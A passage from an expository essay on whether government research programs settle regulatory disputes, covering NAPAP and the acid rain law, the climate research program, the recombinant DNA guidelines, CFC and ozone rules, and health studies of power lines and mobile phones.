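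Much of the factual case in this defence has held up. Peterson and Shriner write that most of those who followed the data came to blame long droughts for most of the period's slower forest growth, in Europe as well as America. But the finding that lakes were unlikely to get worse did not show whether the existing damage was worth repairing, since a stable lake can still have no fish. The figure for anglers also left out everyone who valued a living lake without fishing in it, and GAO had warned that this could make the estimate much too low.

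Loucks, in *Science or politics NAPAP and Reagan*, goes further and accuses the program of supplying assessments to support an earlier decision to postpone controls. The cut in economic work and the attempt to control the outside committee are consistent with that charge, but an overstretched director and disagreements among agencies could also explain them. Several officials with no obvious wish to delay had also found the 1985 draft poor. The slanted summary is better evidence of political influence than the missed deadlines.

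### The law that did not wait

President George H. W. Bush proposed acid rain controls in 1989. According to the EPA's *Overview* of the Clean Air Act Amendments, the Senate passed its version by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, and Bush signed the final text on 15 November 1990. The law required power plants to cut yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by about ten million tons from the 1980 level, and let them trade permits so that the cheapest cuts would come first.

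NAPAP published 27 detailed scientific reports during 1990. Its *1990 Integrated Assessment report*, which used them to compare control policies, did not appear in final form until 1991. Both houses had voted on their bills by May 1990, so Congress made the main decision without the document that was supposed to inform it.

Congress could have known the main findings, which Reason summarised in June 1990. They gave little support to a large and rapid cut. Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) criticised politicians for ignoring them and described how the EPA attacked the credibility of Edward Krug, a NAPAP scientist who had discussed the lake research on the television programme *60 Minutes*. The agency later withdrew its accusations. Political changes explain the law's passage better than the research does. EBSCO's reference article on acid rain policy cites the replacement of Senate majority leader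 Robert Byrd, an opponent of clean-air laws, by George Mitchell, a supporter. It also cites the new head of the EPA and a compromise on car emissions that softened the opposition of John Dingell of Michigan.

The economist Milton Russell judged that NAPAP had virtually no influence on the law. In *NAPAP*, he called the program a scientific success but a short-term policy disappointment, and blamed both late, unclear reporting and politicians who wanted a law more than an explanation. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York accepted that the program had little influence but defended it. In *Acid precipitation and scientific fallout*, he argued that environmentalists had a duty to know the costs and benefits of what they proposed.

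NAPAP's own later reports describe the program more favorably. *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress 2011* (2011) says that the research of the 1980s "culminated in" the acid rain law. That overstates the influence of a program whose best-known conclusions weighed against urgent action. Its defenders are more convincing about what happened after the law passed. Peterson and Shriner point out that the lake survey of the 1980s became the baseline for measuring whether the law worked, and that later surveys showed a large, widespread fall in the sulphur reaching the ground. Congress also kept the program going and told it to report on the law's costs and benefits.

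Janetos answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the science mattered. Knowledge of the atmosphere helped officials set targets and estimate costs, but most of the technical detail never entered the debate over permit trading. NAPAP's elaborate computer model of how acid travels is an example. GAO's *RADM Helps Focus Acid Rain Debate* found that the model arrived two years late, in January 1989, and that NAPAP's own experts were confident existing models were good enough to guide the first phase of cuts. A better model could have improved later decisions, but officials did not need to wait for it to make the first one.

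NAPAP settled some factual questions, such as whether acid rain was ruining crops, but not the dispute over controls, because the politicians who voted for the law were willing to pay far more than Kulp thought the damage justified.

### What the delay may have cost

European governments acted sooner. In July 1985, at Helsinki, 21 countries, including Canada, signed a protocol committing them to cut sulphur emissions or their flow across borders by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the American law did not require its first cuts until 1995. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, which had already made large cuts before the 1980 baseline. Some European governments were also acting on a fear that forests were dying, and later research weakened the case for that fear, so their speed doesn't prove that they had judged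 the evidence better.

The benefits that Americans gave up by waiting look very different now from how they looked at the time:

| Estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Lost fishing in the Adirondacks, 1985 draft in GAO | $0.7 million to $12 million |
| Damage to materials, same draft | $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion |
| Cost of the proposed law, Kulp in 1990 | $4 billion to $7 billion |
| Actual cost of the law, NAPAP in 2011 | about $3 billion |
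| Health benefits of the law in 2010, NAPAP in 2011 | $170 billion to $430 billion |

These amounts are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains very little of the gap. Nearly all of the benefit in the last row comes from people breathing cleaner air, mainly air with fewer fine particles. The 2011 report also mentions clearer views and recovering lakes, but its main total does not include them.

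These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of delay. If Congress had passed the same law one year earlier and power plants had followed the same schedule, each year's benefit would have arrived a year sooner. Without discounting, the total gain would be one extra year at the full level, or between $167 billion and $427 billion at 2010 values after subtracting the cost. The true figure for the 1980s would be lower because the population was smaller and people had less money to spend on avoiding risks. Discounting would reduce it further.

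It is much harder to say how much of the delay NAPAP caused. Opponents of controls cited the unfinished research throughout the 1980s, but they also had a president who shared their view and a majority leader from a coal state. In January 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Acid Rain* reported that Reagan still doubted industry was mainly to blame for acid rain, although his own envoy's report acknowledged industrial causes. The deadlock would probably have lasted until 1989 even without a research program. Still, a one-in-ten chance that NAPAP held up the law by a single year would mean an expected loss of about $17 billion at the lower figure, many times what the program spent.

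Nobody could have made this calculation in 1985. The known benefits were fishing and building repairs, so waiting looked reasonable and Kulp's arithmetic was defensible. The program's mistake was its choice of what to measure. It spent a decade studying lakes, trees and the movement of acid through the air, and gave little attention to the effect that later made up almost the whole economic case for the law.

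Under the law, power plants had cut sulphur dioxide emissions to 64 per cent below the 1990 level by 2009, but NAPAP concluded that many sensitive forests, lakes and streams would not recover without further cuts.

### The climate program

On 16 November 1990, the day after signing the acid rain law, Bush signed the Global Change Research Act. The act gave a legal basis to the US Global Change Research Program, which his administration had started the year before to coordinate federal research on climate and other worldwide environmental changes. The budget began at roughly $1 billion a year, so the program spent about as much every six months as NAPAP had in ten years. NASA took the largest share, mostly for satellites.

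The act required the program to produce information "readily usable by policymakers" and to assess the effects of global change at least every four years. It did not require the government to decide on emissions by any date, or to limit them if the program reached a particular finding. The first national assessment came out in 2000, ten years after the act. The next was also late, and in 2007 a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the law by missing the deadline.

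In *Usable Information for Policy* (1995), Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who co-wrote the history of ozone policy discussed above, found that the program was producing excellent science but failing to give policymakers the usable information the act required. Its planners had concentrated on reducing uncertainty about the climate because they believed better predictions would lead to better decisions. They had paid much less attention to what decision-makers could do with the results. Russell had made nearly the same criticism of NAPAP.

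Critics also charged that the research was a substitute for limits on emissions, and the early history supports them. The first Bush administration spent heavily on climate science while it resisted binding targets in the talks on the 1992 climate treaty, which contained none. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, citing, among other reasons, the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The following year he reorganised the program around the remaining uncertainties.

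One reply to the charge that the climate program postponed action is that emission limits would have failed anyway. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from emission limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Neither objection was about the science, so no climate model result would have resolved them. American satellites and models also supplied much of the evidence on which other countries based their own policies. The reply is strong for the years after 1997 but weaker for the early 1990s, when officials still treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to hold back and a modest first limit would have required far less precision than the program was seeking.

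Later events suggest that the science was no longer the main obstacle to action. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. That November the program published a report, cleared by 13 federal agencies, that named human activity as the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century, but the report did not change his decision.

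## What happened when restrictions came first and research followed?

The acid rain and climate programs put research before rules, but in two other American cases from the 1970s, the restrictions came first. Biologists paused some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Later research suggested that the early DNA rules were stricter than necessary and that the spray-can ban was too weak.

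### Scientists stop their own experiments

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and splices in a piece of DNA from another species. The scientist then puts the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risk, the natural next step was to put the new DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg to object, and Berg postponed it. By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted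 to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Nobody had reported any harm. The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, which turned out to be easier.

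About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, their main difficulty was that they were guessing at hazards that only the deferred experiments could reveal. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, championed a way around this called biological containment, in which scientists would work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Weinberg's reactor engineers had taken a similar approach when they cut emissions.

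On the last morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a draft that ended the moratorium but required safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium and now wanted it to end without such categorical restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had argued in a minority report of one that experiments with animal virus DNA should wait until scientists had developed safer carriers for it. The day after the meeting, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

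### The 1976 rules

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later in 1975, issued full guidelines in June 1976. Talbot explains the guidelines' two scales in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The first, P1 to P4, measured physical containment. A P1 laboratory was much like a hospital laboratory where staff grow bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and in a P3 laboratory air flowed only inwards. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

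The second scale, EK1 to EK3, measured biological containment. EK1 meant using *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. The advisory committee also had to approve data on its survival. The guidelines set a combination of levels from the two scales for each permitted type of experiment and prohibited a few types altogether.

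The NIH could impose all this without proving any danger because it funded the research. A regulator would have found this harder. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering* noted that American workplace safety law applied only to recognised hazards or significant risks, so officials could not have used it against hypothetical ones. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Private companies were therefore free to ignore the guidelines, though most followed them.

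The guidelines had two flaws as an interim rule. First, they had no clear procedure for revision. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that proposals for change could therefore look like violations of a fixed code. Second, as Fredrickson admits, they made the risk harder to measure. Experiments with tumour viruses needed P4 laboratories, which hardly existed. Time's *Doomsday* described one that was almost ready, a trailer on the NIH campus where "worst case" tests with animal tumour viruses were to begin that summer. The main results did not appear until 1979, almost three years after the rules they were meant to test.

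### Falmouth and the polyoma experiments

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether the E. coli strain K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The strain survives poorly in a normal gut, and a bacterium generally needs several traits at once to cause an epidemic. The specialists relied mostly on existing knowledge of infectious disease, and their consensus did not address the fear that harmless bacteria might carry something harmful into the body.

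The polyoma experiments tested that fear directly. Polyoma is a mouse virus that also causes tumours in hamsters. An experiment on mice had a good chance of detecting any infection, because the virus infects them readily and leaves clear traces in their blood. If bacteria carrying all its genes could not infect mice with the virus, bacteria were unlikely to spread a less infectious one.

The researchers first needed to know how dangerous the viral DNA was without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Even so, a typical infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. The infections from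 whole virus and injected DNA showed that the test could detect polyoma, much as the known pulses did in the gravitational-wave dispute.

In companion experiments, the same group inserted the complete viral DNA into K-12 and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them into mice. When each plasmid carried a single copy, no mice became infected. The researchers also joined two copies end to end, an arrangement from which a mouse cell can reassemble a working virus. Injections of purified DNA containing the double copy infected some mice, as did injections of lambda, a virus of bacteria, carrying the same DNA. Both were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

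### How the rules loosened

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, gives the dates of the main revisions:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemption for the least risky, and a procedure for further revision |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, with notice only to a local committee in many cases |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host cells and fewer notices to the NIH |
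| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 experiments and a few similar systems |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

K-12 was the host in about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies, so the 1981 exemption covered most of the field. Anyone could propose a change to the rules. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met to discuss it in public and vote on it. The NIH director then made the final decision. The committee grew from a small group of scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. From then on, the NIH changed the rules about every three months.

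The first loosening of the restrictions came before the polyoma papers were published and four months before the NIH proposed a formal plan for assessing the risks. It relied mainly on the Falmouth consensus and the lack of any reported harm. The polyoma experiments had more influence on later decisions to loosen the restrictions.

In December 1979 Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that the experiments had tested too few hazards. For instance, a study of viral infection could not show what would happen if gut bacteria began to produce a hormone. Other critics thought the double-copy result was a warning. In separate NIH-funded tests, supposedly disabled strains of K-12 had survived in people at higher levels than expected, and nobody had checked whether they passed genes to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that dominate the human gut.

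Supporters of looser rules replied that every cloned form of polyoma was much less dangerous than the natural virus, which scientists already handled. Experience also supported looser rules. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones in over ten years without any demonstrated hazard. This was good evidence against severe or common harm, but weaker evidence against mild or rare harm, since few doctors would have linked a minor illness such as an upset stomach to a laboratory plasmid.

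Rosenberg and Simon were right that the experiments covered only part of the possible danger, but the NIH did not treat the polyoma results as proof that everything was safe. In 1981 David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory and required advance review of certain experiments.

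The dispute over laboratory work was largely over by then. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that three decades of experiments had not accidentally produced a new epidemic disease. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules set the field back by two or three years at most, and thinks the caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. The delay was modest for society, but the period was hard on some of the people involved. Fredrickson spent up to half of his working time on the subject between 1976 and 1978, and the magazine Distillations quotes a letter in which Berg called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous". Twenty years after the conference, Berg and Singer (1995) remembered it in *The recombinant DNA controversy* as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public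 discussion of science policy.

### Supersonic aircraft and a disputed summary

The first large American research program on ozone was about aircraft. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, mostly because of its cost and noise. Later that year Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that nitrogen oxides from the exhaust of 500 such aircraft could destroy a large part of the ozone layer. The Department of Transportation then ran the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, which cost about $20 million and lasted until 1974. The research still mattered after the American project ended because Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had a similar aircraft.

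The program's executive summary emphasised that the roughly 30 supersonic aircraft then planned would have no detectable effect, and that cleaner engines could prevent harm from larger fleets. Many newspapers took this to mean that scientists had cleared supersonic flight. Johnston and other scientists protested because the summary did not state plainly that a fleet of 500 large aircraft with existing engines would thin the ozone layer by a tenth or more, as the technical chapters implied. Everything in the summary was defensible, but it focused on 30 aircraft when the dispute had been about 500. The acid rain program's summary caused a similar quarrel in 1987.

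The aircraft calculations did not last either. In the late 1970s chemists remeasured several reactions, and for a time their models suggested that supersonic exhaust would do little damage or might even add ozone. The program's lasting contribution was a group of scientists who could measure and model the upper atmosphere, many of whom went straight on to study CFCs.

### The spray-can ban

When Molina and Rowland published their argument about CFCs in 1974, nobody in Washington was sure who could regulate them. A federal task force concluded in June 1975 that the gases were "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that agencies start writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences agreed. According to Pielke and Betsill, the Justice Department found that three agencies could regulate different household products, but none had authority over commercial and industrial aerosols.

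The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 filled that gap. Officials then decided to deal first with "nonessential" uses, meaning those that already had substitutes, and later with refrigeration and other uses that were harder to replace. The ban of December 1978 covered only the nonessential uses.

The American restriction on CFCs in spray cans cost manufacturers little because they could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and many customers had already stopped buying the cans. But it didn't cover other American uses of CFCs, and most other countries did much less. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so even steady emissions would keep raising chlorine levels there.

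### How better measurements led experts the wrong way

Scientists continued to estimate how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed about the same. The National Academy of Sciences put the loss at about 7 per cent in 1976 and 16.5 per cent in 1979. It then lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The changes came largely from better laboratory measurements of how fast the gases react with one another.

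In May 1985 the British scientist Joe Farman and two colleagues reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent in the southern spring. This had not been predicted by any of the models, which dealt with reactions between gases. The critical reactions over Antarctica happen on the surfaces of cloud particles in the cold polar winter. They turn chlorine from stable compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns.

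Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster used this episode as a leading example in *Negative learning* (2008). New information can mislead even careful, honest experts in this way. Suppose a model includes nine of the ten processes that matter. As researchers measure those nine more accurately, the model's predictions will agree more closely with one another, but the missing tenth may still make them badly wrong. The researchers will probably also report less uncertainty, because they calculate it only from the processes they know about. Oppenheimer and colleagues built a formal model of climate policy to show that such mistakes can lead to very costly decisions.

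Ozone is a slightly imperfect example. The falling estimates were for average loss around the world over many decades, while Farman had found a seasonal loss over one continent, so someone could accept the 1984 estimate and still be surprised by Antarctica. But a politician who saw the estimates fall twice would naturally have concluded that the problem was shrinking, and opponents of further controls used the 1982 estimate to argue that it was.

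A government that had promised to regulate only once the science was clear might have dropped the subject in 1984, but the United States already had its spray-can ban and the 1977 law. When some EPA officials tried in 1983 to withdraw the agency's 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous, the agency's scientists resisted. Pielke and Betsill point out that a court could have reviewed the withdrawal and demanded evidence that the gases would not endanger health. Nobody had such evidence, so the uncertainty that usually helps opponents of a new rule made this finding hard to withdraw.

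### Montreal and the Antarctic flights

The United Nations Environment Programme began coordinating ozone research in 1977 and drafting a treaty in 1981. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained only vague commitments. Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century.

The negotiators made this deal without knowing what had caused the Antarctic hole. Possible explanations included chlorine, winds lifting ozone-poor air from below, and increased solar activity raising the amount of nitrogen oxides. In December 1987, when the EPA proposed American rules to carry out the protocol, it still assumed for the purpose of those rules that CFCs had not caused the hole.

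Measurements in 1986 and 1987 gave researchers the evidence to choose between chlorine chemistry and wind as explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole. An expedition in 1986 measured unusual chlorine chemistry from the ground. In August and September 1987, as the Montreal talks were ending, a high-altitude research plane flew from southern Chile into the hole. As it crossed the edge, the concentration of chlorine monoxide, a by-product of ozone destruction, rose to more than a hundred times its usual level, and ozone fell almost in step. Wind alone could not explain that pattern. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

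The protocol required its members to review its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, in light of the latest science and technology. A two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' CFC consumption could tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the change would bind all members without a new treaty. In London in June 1990, the members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They gave poorer countries ten more years and set up a fund to help them.

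### Did the science or the law do the work?

In a 1995 article in *Research Policy*, the political scientist W. Henry Lambright gave NASA much of the credit for this outcome. He argued that the agency's managers had built a network of scientists and connected it to the officials who needed their results. He also thought that foreign governments' interest had drawn the United States into the negotiations, and that the discovery of the ozone hole had brought the EPA back to the subject.

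Pielke and Betsill disagree, and the order of events supports them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in November 1984 for failing to act on its own finding. Lee Thomas took over the agency early in 1985 and soon agreed to consider a settlement. Farman's paper did not appear until May 1985. Under the settlement, the EPA promised to do more research, hold workshops and support the Vienna Convention.

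Pielke and Betsill's argument explains what followed less fully. The settlement did not require the EPA to cut CFC production by any amount. They accept Lambright's account for the years after Montreal, when governments had decided to act and needed to know how far to go. They also admit that nobody can be sure what the Reagan administration would have done without the law. Most plausibly, the law kept the question open through the years of reassuring estimates, and governments went from a 50 per cent cut to a ban because of the Antarctic and northern measurements.

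### What made the early restrictions affordable

Both histories eventually included an interim rule, research on whether the rule was right, and a procedure for changing it, but neither had all three at the start. The DNA guidelines had no proper revision procedure for two and a half years, and that gap may have done more harm than the strictness of the original rules. The American spray-can ban had a planned second phase, but it stalled until the lawsuit and the treaty revived it.

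Regulators could act before the evidence was in because the restrictions imposed little burden. Most DNA experiments could continue under the 1976 rules, although some needed expensive laboratories. The scientists affected had asked for restrictions themselves, the industry was tiny, and one agency paid for so much of the work that it could enforce the rules through its grants. Regulators of CFCs started with products that already had substitutes. Later, they dealt with only a few large producers, some of which expected to sell the replacements.

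The scientists who deferred experiments in 1974 also lost little permanently, because they could do the same experiments a few years later if the hazard turned out to be imaginary. An escaped organism that could reproduce might have been impossible to recall, so the case for acting early was strong even though the danger was only a guess. That case would have been weaker if the pause had stopped all recombinant DNA work, because scientists could not have learned from safe experiments.

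The interim rule in the ozone case was cheap, but it prevented only part of the damage, much less than the 80 per cent assumed in the earlier worked example. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, world production was rising again by the mid-1980s, and the chlorine released in those years was still destroying Antarctic ozone decades later.

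## Did large health studies end the disputes over power lines, mobile phones and bisphenol A?

Regulators could ban CFC spray cans with little disruption because shoppers had substitutes. There was no substitute for electricity, and by the end of the 1990s mobile phones were becoming almost as hard to give up. Bisphenol A was used in the lining of most food cans. Governments mostly left all three in use and paid for large health studies to find out whether they should do more.

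### Power lines

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were two to three times more likely than other children to have lived within 40 metres of a high-current power line. The epidemiologist David Savitz later measured magnetic fields in the homes of Denver children and found about twice the risk of cancer where the fields were stronger. Retro Report's short documentary *Power Line Fears* shows television news turning such findings into warnings of an epidemic.

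Congress responded in October 1992 with the Electric and Magnetic Fields Research and Public Information Dissemination program (EMF-RAPID). Congress planned for the program to spend $65 million over five years, with half coming from outside the federal government, mainly from electricity companies. Because outside contributions had to match federal funding, the companies owed less when Congress appropriated less than planned. According to the National Research Council's *Research on Power-Frequency Fields Completed Under the Energy Policy Act of 1992* (1999), the program spent about $41 million in total, of which the government supplied about $20.5 million.

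The Department of Energy administered the money and ran engineering research on how to measure and reduce the fields. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) ran the health research and had to report to Congress on the risk. GAO's *Electromagnetic Fields* (1994) found that the agencies had missed their early milestones, a delay that energy officials blamed on the change of president. The first research money went out in September 1994, nearly two years after the law passed. Even with a one-year extension, the scientists had only about four years.

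NIEHS funded 61 biological projects, mostly on cells and animals, because laboratory work could show whether magnetic fields could cause cancer at all. It chose not to concentrate on new studies of people because these take a long time and other researchers already had several under way. Scientists tried to repeat earlier experiments in which fields had seemed to affect cells, and every attempt gave a negative or unclear result. Nearly all the animal cancer studies were negative too, including one that used fields of up to 5,000 microteslas, compared with the average of 0.1 to 0.2 microteslas that most Americans live in.

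In June 1998 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) brought 30 scientists to Minnesota for nine days to judge the evidence on the health effects of electric and magnetic fields, using the categories of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). NIEHS's *Panel Evaluates Electric and Magnetic Fields for Health Effects* (1998) reports that 19 members called the fields a "possible human carcinogen", eight thought the evidence too poor to classify them, and one thought they probably did not cause cancer. The panel's chairman said the risk was probably quite small. IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many people it is likely to harm.

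NIEHS's final report to Congress, *Health Effects from Exposure to Power-Line Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1999), called the evidence of any health risk weak, but also said that exposure "cannot be recognized as entirely safe". Studies of people showed a fairly consistent association with childhood leukaemia, and nobody had found another explanation for the association. NIEHS advised against strict standards for appliances or a national effort to bury power lines. It recommended cheap measures such as public education, careful siting of new lines and proper household wiring.

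NIEHS also estimated that, if the association was causal, the fields would account for 5 to 15 per cent of childhood leukaemias, or about 2 to 6 extra cases per million children a year. The United States had about 60 million children under 15, so this would mean 120 to 360 extra cases a year. That is a serious toll, but NIEHS thought the probability of any hazard was small, and burying the national power network would have been very expensive.

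### A program that did not fit its question

In 1995, a National Research Council committee reviewing EMF-RAPID warned that the program was unlikely to produce enough data for a formal risk analysis and had no defined method for deciding how large the risk was. The program ended without such an analysis and used the 1998 vote instead.

The committee also criticised NIEHS for funding research through ordinary research grants, which let scientists change direction and did not require a complete report by a fixed date. When the program closed, many results were unpublished and some project summaries had too little detail to judge. The Department of Energy used contracts and got complete reports, but many were of little use because nobody had decided which biological effect the engineers should look for. One team was still working out how to measure exposure while others were already measuring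 it.

Despite these complaints, the National Research Council thought the program had made serious health effects look even less likely. It recommended no further special program and objected that the label "possible human carcinogen" gave the public a conclusion the research did not support. Two official bodies had read almost the same evidence and told the public different things. FindLaw's legal commentary *New Government Report On Possible Links of EMF to Adverse Health Effects* complained that NIEHS had made an earlier consensus less clear.

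NIEHS and the Council's committee disagreed mainly about how much negative experiments should count against positive studies of people. NIEHS said the experiments weakened the case for a causal link but were not enough to dismiss the association. The committee gave them more weight, partly because they used strong, carefully measured fields, whereas estimates of people's exposure at home were crude. EMF-RAPID had spent most of its money on evidence that could make the leukaemia association less plausible but could not explain it.

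### Why the public lost interest

Public alarm had subsided before EMF-RAPID finished. *Electromagnetic fields generate a quarter century of health worries*, in Physics Today, dates the change to 1996, when the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 500 existing studies and found no convincing evidence of harm. Television reported the news as reassuring. In July 1997 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a National Cancer Institute study that compared more than 600 children who had leukaemia with a similar number who did not. The study found little sign of a link between the disease and measured fields, and an editorial in the same issue called for an end to spending on the subject.

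The association with leukaemia remained. In 2000 Ahlbom and colleagues combined the best studies and found that the few children exposed to the strongest fields had about twice the usual risk. But by then people had heard that the worst predictions were wrong. Savitz told Retro Report that if such common fields were dangerous, they should have caused a major public health problem, and they had not. Leukaemia affects about one child in 20,000 a year, so even a doubled risk would mean two in 20,000 among the small share of children with high exposure. Utilities and manufacturers had also taken some inexpensive precautions, such as redesigning electric blankets.

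Later research has found a weaker association. *Pooled analysis of recent studies on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (Kheifets, Ahlbom and colleagues, 2010) combined seven newer studies and found a smaller, less certain increase in risk. *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (Amoon, Swanson and colleagues, 2022) found no increase in four more recent ones. A French study in 2025 by Mancini and colleagues compared 4,117 children who had leukaemia with 44,838 who did not, using detailed calculations of the field at each home. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference in risk from children in fields below 0.1 microteslas, and 2 means roughly double the risk.

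| Analysis | Exposure (microteslas) | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlbom and colleagues, 2000 | 0.4 or more | 2.00 | 1.27 to 3.13 |
| Kheifets and colleagues, 2010 | 0.3 or more | 1.44 | 0.88 to 2.36 |
| Amoon and colleagues, 2022 | 0.4 or more | 1.01 | 0.61 to 1.66 |
| Mancini and colleagues, 2025 | 0.3 or more | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.3 |

Brabant and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a wider set of 21 studies, where the association came mainly from work done before 2000. Amoon and colleagues could not say whether the early result came from poor methods, chance, or a real effect that later disappeared.

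The French result shows why a small risk may be impossible to rule out. Only about 0.3 per cent of the children had estimated exposures of 0.3 microteslas or more, so if the fields made no difference, about 12 of the 4,117 children with leukaemia would be expected in that group. A 30 per cent increase in risk would add about four cases, and chance alone commonly moves a count of 12 by three or four. The Competence Centre for Electromagnetic Fields at Germany's radiation protection office accepts, in *Spotlight on "Residential exposure to magnetic field due to high-voltage power lines"* (2026), that the study could have detected an increase of about 70 per cent but not one much smaller. Whether there is a smaller increase is close to what Weinberg called a trans-scientific question, at least in a country the size of France.

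The study also found that children under five who lived within 50 metres of a high-voltage line had about 1.6 times the usual risk, or 3.2 times when researchers used only the most precise addresses. The strength of the field made no difference, so something else about those places may be responsible, or the finding may be an error. An EU scientific committee still rates the evidence for a link with childhood leukaemia as weak overall, according to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Preliminary Opinion on potential health effects of exposure*. The energy news site Canary Media reports that health fears regularly return when companies propose new lines.

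EMF-RAPID therefore helped settle the policy in the limited sense that Americans did not get strict rules and most stopped asking for them. But it did not persuade everyone who had been worried at the start. David Carpenter, a public health researcher at Albany, was still concerned in 2014.

### Mobile phones and the male rats

In May 1999, as EMF-RAPID was ending, the FDA asked the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing program based at NIEHS, to study the radio waves from mobile phones. The program's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation Studies* puts the cost at $30 million and the time at more than ten years. The final reports came out in November 2018. The researchers tested 2G and 3G signals, which were standard when they designed the studies and were still used for calls and texts.

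Researchers kept rats and mice in specially built chambers and exposed their whole bodies to radio waves for about nine hours a day, in ten-minute bursts, for up to two years. The rats' exposure began before birth. Groups of 90 male rats received 1.5, 3 or 6 watts per kilogram of body weight. The lowest level is close to the maximum American rules allow in any small part of a phone user's body, but a phone exposes mainly the tissue next to it.

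The program grades its findings as clear, some, equivocal or no evidence of cancer. In draft reports in February 2018, it found "some evidence" that radio waves caused a rare heart tumour in male rats. Outside experts reviewed the drafts in March and favoured a stronger grade. According to NIEHS, the grades in the final reports were "clear evidence" for the heart tumours and "some evidence" for tumours in the brain and adrenal gland. Results for female rats and for mice of both sexes were equivocal.

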